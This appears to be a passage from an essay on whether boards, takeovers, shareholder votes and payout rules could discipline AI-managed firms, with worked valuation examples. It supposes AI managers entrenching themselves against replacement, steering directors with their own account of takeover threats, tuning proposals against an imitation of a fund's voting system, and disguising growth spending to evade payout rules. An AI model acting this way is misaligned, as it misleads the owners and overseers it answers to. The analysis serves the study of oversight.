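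An inspector could also test whether boards can oversee AI managers. Suppose a board reviews 200 investment proposals in a year. In 20 of them, chosen at random, the inspector secretly has the AI manager present a worthless expansion as a profitable one, and cancels the project before the company spends any money. The directors follow their usual procedures. If they reject 15 of the 20 false proposals and only 9 of the other 180, they can tell good management from bad. If they reject 1 of the 20 and 9 of the 180, they have rejected 5% of each group, which is no better than chance. Repeating the trial with human managers would show whether AI management caused any failure. Repeating it with reviewing systems, from the same supplier and from a different one, would show whether a second model could correct that failure.

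## Whether takeovers and shareholder votes would still threaten management

If a board fails to control an AI manager, shareholders can elect different directors or sell their shares to a buyer who will replace the board. During the takeovers of the 1980s, human executives learned to fear a low share price. With an AI manager, the cost of a takeover and the buyer's gain from it could both be quite different.

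### How a low share price attracts a buyer

In the early 1960s, economists and lawyers judged mergers mainly by whether they would reduce competition. Henry Manne's *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965) proposed that many mergers happen because control of a company is valuable in itself. Manne assumed that a company's share price closely follows how well its managers run it. The further the price falls below what better managers could achieve, the more a buyer can gain by replacing the current ones. This incentive protects small shareholders, who benefit without having to act. McChesney (1999), in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, notes that Manne's article contained no mathematics and never specified what the better managers would do differently.

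The economist Robin Marris had already expressed the threat as a formula in *The Economic Theory of 'Managerial' Capitalism* (1964). In his model, managers want growth, for much the same reasons as Galbraith's specialists, but they also want to keep their jobs. Their risk of losing those jobs depends on the ratio of the firm's market value to its book capital, which is roughly what investors have put in plus the profit the firm has kept.

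In a simple version, a firm earns a return r on its capital, grows at a steady rate g, and pays for all its growth out of profit. For each 100 of capital it earns 100r, reinvests 100g and pays the rest to shareholders. An investor who buys the firm for a price P receives that dividend, plus a gain of gP as the firm grows. If investors require a return of k, the price settles where

100(r − g) + gP = kP

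Solving for P and dividing by the capital gives

market value / capital = (r − g)/(k − g)

as long as g is less than k. *Book Value Multiples*, a chapter from a textbook on valuation, derives the same formula and concludes that a stable firm is worth more than its book value only if r is greater than k.

Suppose the firm earns a return on capital, r, of 8%, and shareholders require a return, k, of 10%. If the firm grows at 6%, it pays out only 2 for each 100 of capital and is worth 2/0.04, or 50. Without growth it would pay out 8 and be worth 80. A buyer could offer 60, spend another 5 on lawyers and bankers, stop the expansion and make a profit of 15. Any bid would be profitable if its premium and costs came to less than 30, the difference between the two values.

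The threat applies only to growth that earns too little. If r were 12%, the firm would be worth 150 with growth and 120 without it, so a buyer would have no reason to stop the growth.

Marris's managers therefore grow as fast as they can without making a bid worthwhile. For the firm that earns 8%, the limit depends on how expensive a takeover is:

| Premium and costs of a bid, per 100 of capital | Market value below which a bid pays | Fastest growth that attracts no bid |
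|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 60 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 50 | 6.0% |
| 40 | 40 | 6.7% |

Even a modest obstacle to takeovers gives managers a good deal of freedom. Raising the cost of a bid from zero to 10 lets them increase the company's growth rate from zero to 3.3%, while raising the cost from 30 to 40 adds less than one percentage point.

### What makes takeovers difficult

Scattered shareholders can obstruct a bid that would benefit them all. *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) challenged the common belief that a badly run company with many small owners is easy to take over. Suppose a buyer offers 60 for a firm that would be worth 80 under its control. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed would rather keep the shares and own part of the firm worth 80. When everyone reasons this way, nobody sells for less than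 80, and the buyer has no profit left to cover the costs of the bid.

A buyer can still profit from shares bought quietly before the bid. Buying 10% of the firm at the old price of 50 would bring a gain of 3 per 100 of capital, so the bid is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Grossman and Hart also considered charter provisions that would keep shareholders who refuse to sell from sharing fully in the improvement. Their argument must be incomplete, since so many bids succeeded in the 1980s, but it explains why a large gap in value does not guarantee a bid.

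Boards also have their own defences. The best known is the poison pill, which Baker describes as the strongest deterrent to a hostile bid in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (2025). It gives every shareholder except the bidder the right to buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's holding passes a set limit. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $50 each and the bidder holds 15 million. The other shareholders might get the right to buy one new share for $25 for every share they own. If they all do so, there will be 185 million shares worth about $38.50 each. The bidder's holding will have lost about $172 million in value and fallen from 15% of the company to about 8%.

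Delaware's courts accepted the poison pill in 1985. A board can adopt one quickly, so even a company without a pill has what lawyers call a "shadow pill". *Shadow pills, visible pill policy, and firm value* (2026) warns that studies of visible pills alone may therefore miss part of the pill's economic effect.

A bidder can remove a poison pill by winning control of the board, but a staggered board makes this slow. If shareholders elect only three of nine directors each year, a bidder needs to win at two annual meetings to get a majority. The bidder has to finance the attempt throughout, while management looks for a friendlier buyer.

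Shares with extra votes can rule out a hostile takeover, because nobody can buy control from a founder who refuses to sell. They also weaken large investors who want to vote against management. Davis reports that the fund manager BlackRock owns 6.1% of Google's parent company, Alphabet, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, but has only 2.5% of the votes. Firms that hold one another's shares can also block a bid by agreeing not to sell.

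### What managers did when the law protected them

Laws that made takeovers harder let economists study how managers behave when they have less fear of a takeover. In the 1980s many American states passed business combination laws, which typically make a hostile buyer wait three to five years before merging with the target. Because these laws apply to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their plants are, researchers can compare plants in the same place whose owners are under different laws.

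Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, compared companies before and after state laws protected them from takeovers. Wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. The companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers may generally prefer a quiet life to building an empire.

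Galbraith would have predicted only part of this. He thought specialists hated dismissing one another, which fits the higher wages and the reluctance to close plants, but he also expected them to use their freedom to expand the firm. In Marris's terms, the protected managers seem to have accepted a lower return (r) instead of choosing faster growth (g). If a firm with no growth lets its return slip from 8% to 7%, its value falls from 80 to 70, so laziness, like expansion, can attract a buyer.

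Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, object that such studies misjudge which companies were protected from takeovers. Massachusetts, for example, passed its business combination law in 1989, but an earlier law had given companies there very strong protection from 1976 until the Supreme Court struck down a similar law in 1982. Nearly half of the years classified as unprotected in the data were therefore protected. Some companies had also lobbied for the new laws, so the laws were not an outside shock.

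A 2015 draft of the same research by Karpoff and Wittry repeated tests from eight earlier studies, covering seven measures such as investment, cash holdings and debt. Once they controlled for other laws, court decisions and companies' own defences, business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven. Among companies with their own defences, the laws had no statistically significant effect on any of them. The tests did not cover wages or plant openings, so they cast doubt on Bertrand and Mullainathan's method but do not directly overturn the quiet-life result. Baker, using newer statistical methods, finds little reliable evidence that the laws changed companies' behaviour. That would make sense if every board already had a shadow pill, because another defence would have added very little.

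The evidence that managers protected from takeovers seek a quiet life is therefore shaky, but the evidence here that they rush to expand is no better. Neither finding is much of a guide to AI managers. An AI system doesn't find plant closures painful or enjoy a short working day, though one trained to be agreeable might still raise wages and avoid dismissals, as Luna did with an employee who was late. An AI manager that favoured growth would have no desire for an easy life to restrain it, so shareholders would need the takeover threat more.

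### A bid for an AI-managed firm

A buyer could install a different model as soon as the deal closed. In Marris's example, however, stopping the expansion immediately rather than after three years would only raise the firm's value to the buyer from about 77 to 80. Avoiding severance payments and the loss of senior staff might save the buyer more than the speed would.

Easy replacement could even discourage bids. If anyone could rent the better model, shareholders would know that the firm could be worth 80 and would refuse to sell for 60, while competing buyers would push up the price. A human buyer with an unusual plan, by contrast, has an advantage that others cannot easily copy. But shareholders might not need a buyer, since they could keep the whole gain of 30 by electing directors who would install the new model.

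Replacement is this easy only if another model can run the business equally well. Suppose the successor cannot use the old system's knowledge of suppliers and customers, and so earns 6% instead of 8%. Without growth, the firm would then be worth 60, only 10 more than before. A premium of 10 would use up the entire gain.

An AI manager could increase this dependence by expanding into the business it knows best. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, describe how human chief executives can become harder to replace by growing the firm in directions that suit their talents. If an incumbent earns a return on capital one percentage point higher than any successor would, dismissing it costs $1 million a year in a firm with $100 million of capital and $5 million in a firm with $500 million. An AI manager could become harder to replace in the same way without trying to protect itself,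 because it would forecast most confidently in the markets where it has the most data.

Buyers could also use AI to examine a target. A system that read every contract, invoice and maintenance record in a few days might find waste that a team of accountants would miss. It could also help buyers avoid overpaying, a mistake Campeau made when it bought Federated. But a board that opposes a bid doesn't have to open the company's records, so AI would mainly help buyers in friendly deals.

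A buyer who knows more than the shareholders can also be at a disadvantage. If the buyer has read the records and offers 60, shareholders may suspect that the firm is worth more than 60 even under its present manager. Burkart and Lee (2014) analyse how outsiders can overcome shareholders' lack of information, for example by giving up some private benefit of control in a way that reveals what the shares are worth. A buyer might do this by publishing the audit, although other bidders could then use it.

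The most serious difficulty arises if outsiders cannot tell how good the AI manager is. Suppose a firm is growing at 6% and investors think its projects are equally likely to earn 8% or 12%. The firm is worth 50 in the first case and 150 in the second, so its shares trade at 100. If the projects in fact earn only 8%, the firm would be worth 80 to a buyer who stopped the growth, so nobody will pay 100 for it. The bad manager is safe because investors cannot distinguish it from a good one, and Manne's assumption that the share price follows the quality of management no longer holds.

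Opacity can also attract bids that don't improve the firm. If investors demanded a return of 12% instead of 10% from a firm they didn't understand, its value would fall from 50 to 33. A buyer who understood the firm and was content with 10% would gain 17 without improving anything. Humphery-Jenner (2011) argues in *Anti-takeover provisions as a source of innovation and value creation* that innovative companies face this risk because their share prices can be low even when their managers are doing well. Some protection from takeovers might therefore help the shareholders of an AI-managed firm, but it would also protect a bad manager.

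An AI manager could prepare for a bid long before anyone made one. It could monitor trading in the firm's shares daily, work out which buyers might be interested and have a poison pill drafted for each. In a Delaware company with an ordinary board, human directors would still have to adopt the pill, but they might rely on the manager's own account of the danger. The executives could also sign a contract that let the AI supplier withdraw the model if the firm changed hands. A buyer would then have to pay either to switch suddenly to another system or to get the supplier's consent.

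A manager that pursued size could also stay just within Marris's limit. Human managers do not know exactly how low the share price can fall before someone bids, so cautious ones leave a margin. If an AI manager estimated the premium and costs at 20, it could grow at 4.9% every year. An AI manager with the same goals as its owners would not do this on its own, but executives who hoped to keep their titles might tell it to.

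The takeover threat could be stronger or weaker for AI managers than it is for human managers. It would be stronger if outsiders could measure an AI manager's performance and another model could do its work. If neither were true, a firm could waste a lot of money before a takeover bid became worthwhile.

### Shareholders who vote with AI

Voting is cheaper than buying a company, and it may matter more if almost any board could install a better manager. Large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, so they have usually had help from proxy advisers, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, which research ballot questions and recommend how to vote.

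In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using proxy advisers in the United States and replaced them with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, gives recommendations to the bank's portfolio managers and handles the voting (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). The advisers are turning to AI as well. Glass Lewis merged with the technology company Clarity AI in September (Dina, 2026, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*).

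The proxy advisers were already under political pressure when the bank made its decision. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to investigate them, according to Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. The Justice Department has since signalled that it may take antitrust action against ISS, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. In December Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), urged investment advisers to rely less on any single source of voting advice. He also considers them responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

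AI could make these votes better informed. An investor that holds shares in 3,000 companies and votes on ten questions at each annual meeting makes 30,000 decisions a year, most of them within a few months. At an hour each, that is a year's full-time work for about 15 people. An AI system could read every company's accounts and identify which companies were reinvesting profit at 8% when shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere.

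Sadowsky (2026), in *When AI decides how shareholders vote, boards need to rethink governance*, fears that AI will instead make challenges to managers quieter and harder to trace. Sadowsky, who sits on several company boards, argues that AI voting moves judgement into the choice of training data, the weight given to each factor and the rules for overriding the system, where few people see it. A system might also confuse a company's chair with a namesake from a scandal elsewhere, and the board might learn of the mistake only from the result of the vote.

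Managers could exploit a voting system they could predict. American funds publish their past votes, so an AI manager could use them to train an imitation of a fund's system. Before asking shareholders to approve a $500 million acquisition, it could write a thousand versions of the explanation and use the one most likely to win the imitation's vote. Human executives also tailor proposals to their investors, but they can't test that many versions.

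For now, investors' votes are probably becoming harder to predict. When many funds followed two advisers, a company could largely predict their votes from those advisers' policies. TheCorporateCounsel.net's *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform* (2026) calls the new situation a "fragmentation era" for investor votes. That era could end if investors' separate AI systems came to run on the same two or three models. An AI manager built on one of those models might then predict the votes fairly well by considering how it would vote.

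Predictable votes can also help owners if the votes depend on something that managers cannot change with better wording. A fund could announce that it would vote against the directors of any company that had reinvested most of its profit at a return of less than 10% for three years. Management could predict that vote, but could avoid it only by earning more, paying out more or falsifying the accounts. Because of that last possibility, the fund would need independent auditors more than it would need to keep its voting policy secret.

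Better analysis achieves little if the largest shareholders do not use it. In 2021 the small investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on Exxon's board. Davis attributes this to the support of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three index fund managers that together own about a quarter of the average American corporation. In December 2026 the SEC told advisers with passive strategies, such as index funds, that they may stop voting. Almazora (2026) reports in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* that they may also abstain, use pass-through voting, which lets the fund's own investors decide, or use mirror voting, which splits the fund's votes in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes.

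Mirror voting could change the outcome of a challenge like the one at Exxon. Suppose index funds own 25 of every 100 shares, and a challenger gets the votes of 30 of the other 75. The challenger wins with 55% of the vote if the funds support it, but loses with 40% if they vote in the same proportions as everyone else. Mirroring also gives insiders more influence, since executives with 15 of the 100 shares would in effect control 20% of the vote. Pass-through voting could help owners more, especially if the funds' investors had AI systems to study the ballot questions for them.

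Shareholders were a little more willing to oppose management in 2026. Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, the highest in recent years (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). But shareholders made fewer proposals, and average support was still well short of a majority.

### A bid that would test the threat

The most useful evidence would come from a listed AI-managed firm with equal votes for every share. The firm would have to earn 8% for several years while investors required 10%, keep expanding, and trade at around 50 per 100 of capital. If a buyer took it over, replaced the model and stopped the expansion, later profits would show whether the old model had been hard to replace. If the return stayed at 8%, the buyer would have gained the full 30 per 100 of capital. A fall to 6% would mean that much of the firm's value had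 depended on the old model. If nobody bid even though a takeover would cost far less than 30, or if the firm's defences defeated every attempt, takeovers would pose little threat to management.

One case could be luck, so researchers would need to compare how often a bid or a vote removed the management of AI-managed firms and of human-managed firms with similar valuations and defences. They should also look at the AI-managed firms that nobody tried to buy. If those firms cut back their least profitable expansion after the first successful bid for an AI-managed firm, the threat of takeover would be working as Manne described.

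## Whether firms that finance themselves could ignore investors

A takeover bidder has to seek out a badly run firm, but a firm that needs new money has to go to investors itself. They can ask to see its plans and refuse to invest if they don't like them. A firm that pays for its growth out of retained earnings doesn't face this scrutiny. Galbraith thought few other developments had changed capitalism as much as firms' ability to finance themselves.

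Galbraith wrote that lenders, unlike suppliers of labour or raw materials, have traditionally had some say in how a firm uses what they provide. They are also most likely to refuse a firm money when it has made a mistake and needs the money urgently. By 1976 American businesses were saving $198 billion a year, over two and a half times as much as individuals, so the largest firms seldom needed outside money. Shareholders could call for a bigger dividend at the annual meeting, but according to Galbraith the officers listened respectfully and ignored them.

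In *Corporations Big and Small*, Berle (1965) estimated that large corporations got about 90% of the new capital they needed from their own income. He added that when someone buys shares from another investor, the money goes to the seller, not the company. Investors who lose faith in a self-financing firm can therefore push down its share price without reducing its budget.

### How fast a firm can grow on its own money

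A firm can add to its capital whatever profit it does not pay out, so

growth from internal funds = share of profit retained × return on capital

A firm that earns 12 a year on each 100 of capital can grow at 12% without outside funds if it reinvests all its profit, or at 6% if it reinvests half. Growing at 8% takes 8 of the 12 and leaves 4. Growing at 40% takes 28 from outside in the first year, and more each year after that as the firm gets bigger. A firm that loses money needs outside funds even to stay the same size once it has used up its savings.

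| Planned growth | Firm losing 5% a year | Firm earning 12% | Firm earning 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | needs 13 | 4 to spare | 22 to spare |
| 20% | needs 25 | needs 8 | 10 to spare |
| 40% | needs 45 | needs 28 | needs 10 |

If the firm in the middle column raised the 28 by selling shares at the value of the capital behind them, the new investors would own 28 of its 140 of capital, or 20%, after one year. After five such years, the original owners would hold only about a third of the firm. Investors who put in that much money have good reason to study the firm's plans first, unlike the small shareholders who ignore the ballot.

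A firm's return has to be measured after setting aside money to replace equipment that wears out. Suppose all of a firm's capital is in computers, and its accounts show a return of 12% on the assumption that they last six years. If they really last four, the firm has to set aside 25 a year for each 100 of capital instead of about 17, and its true return is under 4%. It could not finance even modest growth from its own profits.

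A self-financing firm also has to survive bad years, since a shortage of capital would, in Galbraith's words, "promptly revive the power of the capitalist". Yet in 1970, when the railway company Penn Central was asking for a government loan to avoid bankruptcy, one of its executives still did not think the government would presume to interfere in management. A more prudent firm would build up a reserve. The firm that earns 12% and grows at 8% could save its spare cash for three years and then just about cover two years of 5% losses, if it stopped expanding.

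A management that wants growth therefore has its own reasons to want profit. In his theory of profits, the economist Adrian Wood assumes that companies trying to maximize growth must rely heavily on the profits they keep, because their borrowing and new share issues are limited. So high profits would not show that an AI manager was working for the shareholders.

### Forcing the cash out

On this account, shareholders should worry most about a firm with plenty of money and few good uses for it. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers are reluctant to pay out free cash flow to shareholders because it gives them power and lets them expand, which brings the pay and promotions Galbraith described. Shareholders' problem is getting managers to "disgorge the cash" rather than invest it at returns below the cost of capital or waste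 it.

One way to keep such a firm answerable to investors is to have it pay out so much cash that it must raise new money from them. Jensen credits this idea to earlier work, including an article by the legal scholar Frank Easterbrook (1984). Investors' scrutiny can justify paying dividends and raising new money in the same year, which would otherwise look like a waste of fees. Suppose the firm that earns 12 per 100 of capital and needs 8 for growth pays out 10 instead of 4. It must then raise 6 from investors, who will examine its plans before they agree. If raising money costs 5% of the amount, shareholders pay 0.3 a year for an inspection that none of them would have organized alone.

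But managers can cut a dividend whenever they like, though the share price falls when they do. Jensen thought debt would commit them more firmly to paying out cash. The firm borrows money to buy back shares, and its lenders can then take it to a bankruptcy court if it does not pay them. Suppose a firm with 100 of capital earns 12 a year, and it borrows 80 of that capital at 10%. Interest takes 8 of the 12, leaving only 4 for managers to spend.

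Bonuses and the threat of dismissal work only on a manager that wants something, but interest payments take cash out of the firm whatever an AI manager wants. The fear of bankruptcy might have no effect on it, but it would still have less to spend. This restraint weakens with time, however. If the firm never borrows again and reinvests everything left after interest, its capital doubles in about twelve years, and interest then takes only a third of its profit. Somebody also has to decide to borrow. In a buyout the new owners decide, but in an ordinary company the board would, probably on the manager's advice.

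Jensen's main evidence came from oil companies. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the industry's income soared just as falling consumption and rising costs meant the industry should shrink. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring for oil even though the returns were below the cost of capital. Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent yielded oil worth between less than 60 cents and 90 cents. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment, and such purchases were among the least successful of the decade.

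When takeovers, or the threat of them, made some of these companies borrow, buy back shares and cut exploration, their shareholders gained. The gains at Phillips, Unocal and Arco were 20% to 35% of market value. Diamond-Shamrock's value fell by 2% on the day it announced a 43% dividend cut and a larger exploration budget.

Part of the gain from borrowing came from taxes, since companies can deduct interest from taxable profit, but Jensen pointed out that share prices also rose in exchanges of securities that had no tax effect. He wrote too early to know how the most indebted firms would fare, and said that a thorough test would need time and another recession. Many later buyouts defaulted, which showed that debt on that scale can be an expensive way to discipline managers.

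The oil industry is still a useful comparison for AI-managed firms because its trouble came from success, which left managers with more money than the industry could use. They did not need investors' approval for what they did with it.

### What firms earned on the profit they kept

If investors' questions improve a firm's decisions, firms should earn more on money they have to ask for than on money they already have. Baumol, Heim, Malkiel and Quandt looked for this difference in 1970. Mueller's *Rates of return on corporate investment* reports that they estimated large corporations earned between 3.0% and 4.6% on reinvested cash flow, significantly less than on money from new debt or new shares. Shareholders could have earned 13% to 18% over the same period by investing in the stock market as a whole.

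The gap is suspiciously large. The four economists compared how much firms invested in one period with how their profits changed in a later one. Mueller objects that accounting profit is a poor measure of what an investment earns, and that the answer depends on how long the researcher assumes an investment takes to pay off. If a factory starts to earn money in its sixth year, a study that stops after five will count it as a failure. Other economists soon challenged the findings, and the papers that followed were divided on whether the result held.

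The result is also hard to interpret as evidence about scrutiny, because firms that sell new shares are often young and have good opportunities, while firms that finance themselves are often old and in declining industries. The young firms might have earned more even without scrutiny.

Mueller's own study avoids the first two problems by using share prices. Suppose a firm worth $1,000 million invests $300 million over several years, while its old assets lose $100 million in value. If the investment was worth what it cost, the firm should now be worth $1,200 million. If the firm is worth only $1,150 million, each dollar invested produced about 83 cents of value. Mueller applied this method to 699 large corporations from 1970 to 1988, and the returns were consistent with the complaint that managers were investing badly. The returns do not show whether the managers wanted growth or had poor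 judgement.

The method assumes that the stock market values firms correctly on average. That may be reasonable for a steelmaker but is less so for an AI-managed firm whose projects outsiders cannot assess. Researchers would also need to track the profits of individual projects, and the AI manager might keep those records.

Some writers think that investors' demands do more harm than managers' freedom. *Controlling the Market for Corporate Control* describes how nineteenth-century American owner-managers used retained earnings to turn new ventures into going concerns. It argues that takeover pressure later biased many leading industrial corporations against innovative responses to foreign competitors. The OECD, in a passage that the economist J. W. Mason quotes, complains that stock markets reward companies for dividends and buybacks and punish those that invest more.

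Jensen's theory allows for much of this, because its definition of free cash flow excludes money the firm could spend on profitable projects. The disagreement is about who can recognize such projects. If an AI manager could see further ahead than investors, shareholders would lose by making it ask their permission. But they would need evidence of its foresight other than its own forecasts.

### Who was paying for AI in 2026

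The companies building AI depended heavily on outside money in 2026. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds that year, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

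Most of these companies borrowed to grow faster, not to cover losses. Like the firm that earns 12% and wants to grow at 40%, they could have financed slower growth themselves. They therefore answer to investors because they want to grow faster than their profits can fund. Galbraith's technostructure avoided this by expanding only about as fast as its profits allowed.

However, they might not be able to slow down quickly. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. The figure, which is not an estimate of losses, adds leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities to the debt they have already issued. A company that has promised to rent a data centre for fifteen years owes the rent even if it stops growing.

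OpenAI was in a weaker position. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Four such quarters would bring the loss to nearly $44 billion. While losses continue, OpenAI can operate only as long as investors and lenders fund it.

They had reason to hesitate that autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web. Shares in chip companies lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After a fall of that size, a company has to issue about a third more shares to raise the same sum. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes repeated swings in what investors expected AI companies to earn.

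Dependence on investors restrains a firm only if they choose carefully what to fund. In a boom, they may pay for expansion that a cautious board would refuse. The Bank of England also calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". A chip maker that lends to a customer wants that customer to buy more chips, so it is unlikely to object that the customer is growing too fast.

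The bond issues and losses are evidence about AI suppliers, which people still run. An AI-managed supermarket chain would rent its model and leave the supplier to raise money for data centres. Capital markets might affect the chain only if investors became less willing to fund the supplier and it raised its prices.

### When the money is no longer needed

Firms that rent AI could become self-financing fairly easily. Suppose a distributor with $100 million of capital earns $12 million a year, and replaces managers who cost $3 million with an AI system that costs $1 million. Its return on capital rises from 12% to 14%, and so does the fastest rate at which it can grow without outside funding. But competitors can do the same, and if they all cut prices, customers will get most of the saving.

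The change would have to be much larger for AI suppliers. A company that earned 30% on its capital would still need outside money to grow at 40%, but it would have 10% of its capital to spare if growth slowed to 20%, and 22% if growth slowed to 8%. Growth at 40% cannot last long, since it makes a company almost thirty times bigger in ten years. A successful supplier would therefore probably stop needing investors eventually, perhaps suddenly, and its best opportunities might run out at about the same time. The oil companies also had high income and poor prospects.

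A firm that could finance itself would not be safe forever, because it would have earnings to retain only while it kept its customers. Digitopoly points out that, on Galbraith's theory, the most valuable companies should have been those with the most revenue to spend on big investments and large workforces, but that by 2017 they were not. Shareholders could still lose out if managers spent the retained earnings before the customers left.

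However, many mature companies have paid their shareholders a great deal. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, estimated that if 25 large industrial companies with long records of paying dividends had never paid them, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash by 2002, or 51% of their assets, instead of $160 billion. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, companies at the stage of distributing cash account for most of the public stock market's value and earnings.

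This counts against the claim that self-financing firms ignore investors. The managers of those 25 companies could have kept far more than they did. Perhaps they feared takeovers, owned shares themselves or thought that a respectable company pays a dividend. An AI manager would not own shares, and its company might be hard to take over. Whether it would also think that a respectable company pays a dividend would depend on its training.

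### Who decides on dividends

The law leaves dividends to the directors, but Galbraith thought this power meant little in practice because directors normally accepted management's recommendation on how much profit to keep. He counted dividends among the most routine decisions a board makes. A shareholder who objects can sell, but the buyer then faces the same problem, and the sale takes no cash out of the firm.

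Courts seldom interfere. In 1919 Michigan's Supreme Court did order the Ford Motor Company to pay a special dividend of about $19 million, after the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of its shares, sued. Henry Ford had built up a large surplus and wanted to spend it on expansion and cheaper cars. But the judges refused to stop the expansion, because they did not think they were qualified to run a car company. Courts would presumably be no more willing to overrule an AI manager's forecasts.

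Governments can also tax firms that retain too much income. *Corporate Income Retention* reports that the United States had a penalty tax on "excessive" retained income by 1939. Such a tax influences managers who care what shareholders receive. At a rate of 30%, a manager that pursued size would still retain income, because it could invest $7 of every $10 it kept and none of what it paid out. The firm would grow more slowly, but shareholders would not receive any more money.

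A company's charter could give stronger protection by requiring the firm to pay out, say, two thirds of its profit. The firm that earns 12 would then have to pay out 8, and could grow at only 4% unless investors agreed to put money back. This would force the firm to undergo the inspection that Easterbrook described, and the directors would not have to judge any of the manager's projects. A firm with excellent projects would lose a little in fees, and it might fall behind competitors that kept all their profit.

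The rule would be easy to evade if it relied on reported profit. Accountants usually treat research and advertising as costs, but both can expand a firm, and Mueller counts them as investment. If the AI manager spent 6 on them, reported profit would fall from 12 to 6 and the required dividend from 8 to 4. The manager could also invest the remaining 2, putting a total of 8 into growth without asking anyone. The rule would have to cover all spending meant to expand the firm, and an auditor outside the manager's control would have to decide which spending qualified.

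### The first AI-managed firm with cash to spare

The best time to find out whether such a firm ignores investors would be just after it stops needing their money. Suppose an AI-managed firm has sold new shares every year, its projects have earned 12%, and investors require 10%. Its profits then overtake its spending, and its good projects soon run out. If the firm pays out whatever it cannot invest at 10%, something other than the need for money made it serve its shareholders. If it keeps expanding into projects that earn 6%, and its payouts stay low even after the board has asked for cash, it has failed the cash test.

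Even then, the manager might have misjudged its projects. A windfall would help to separate a mistake from a preference for growth. If the firm won $500 million in a lawsuit unrelated to its prospects, the verdict would not change its list of worthwhile projects. A manager that had already funded all of them would have no good reason to invest more. Researchers could collect such cases and compare what AI-managed and human-managed firms did with the money. They would need to study firms that were too large or too well defended for anyone to buy, because other firms might pay shareholders only because the manager, or the board above it, feared a takeover bid.

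## Whether firms could own one another and leave shareholders without a majority

A firm with spare cash can also buy shares in other firms, and those firms can buy shares in it. Other companies might then hold most of the votes in the firm, and their managers would prefer that no firm's management be replaced. Economists call it cross-shareholding when two or more firms hold each other's shares, and circular ownership when a longer chain of shareholdings leads back to the firm where it began.

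### Two firms that own most of each other

Suppose firms A and B each have assets of 100, not counting their shares in each other, and each holds 60% of the other. Each firm is worth its own assets plus 60% of its partner. The two are identical, so they have the same value V:

V = 100 + 0.6V

V = 100/(1 − 0.6) = 250

Outside shareholders hold the other 40% of each firm, and each stake is worth 100. Together the stakes equal the 200 that the two firms' assets are worth. The remaining 300 of apparent value is double counting, because each firm's largest holding is partly a claim on itself. Outsiders therefore own all the value but cast only 40% of the votes. A's managers cast the other 60% at B's annual meeting, and B's managers do the same at A's, so neither management can lose an election unless the other turns against it.

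Two firms can come to own majorities of each other without making their shareholders any poorer. Suppose each starts with assets of 100, of which 60 is cash, and spends the cash to buy 60% of the other from outside shareholders at a fair price. Each firm's outside shareholders now have 60 in cash and shares worth 40, but they have sold their majority, one holder at a time. The firms could also do this without cash by swapping newly issued shares, though American stock exchanges generally require a shareholder vote before a listed company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing ones.

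Cross-shareholding also makes dividends look more generous than they are. Suppose A and B each earn 10 from their own business and pay a dividend of 10, of which 4 goes to outside shareholders and 6 to the other firm. Each management can truthfully report that it paid out all its operating profit, although the two firms together have kept 60% of it. Each firm's outside shareholders would receive the full 10 only if both firms also passed on the dividends they received, which would require each to pay out 25.

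### Rules against voting through a partner

Delaware's corporation law stops these two firms from using their shares to control each other. Under section 160(c), a corporation cannot vote its own shares, and neither can another corporation in which it holds, directly or indirectly, a majority of the shares that elect the directors. Because A holds 60% of B, B cannot vote its shares in A, and A cannot vote its shares in B for the same reason. In each firm, only the outsiders' 40 shares in every 100 can vote, so a buyer needs 21 of them to control it.

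A very literal reading of the rule would let one of the two firms vote its shares in the other. Once B's shares in A lose their votes, B no longer holds a majority of the shares that can vote in A, so A could vote its shares in B. Even then, A's outside shareholders would control A and, through it, B, so both managements would still answer to some outsiders.

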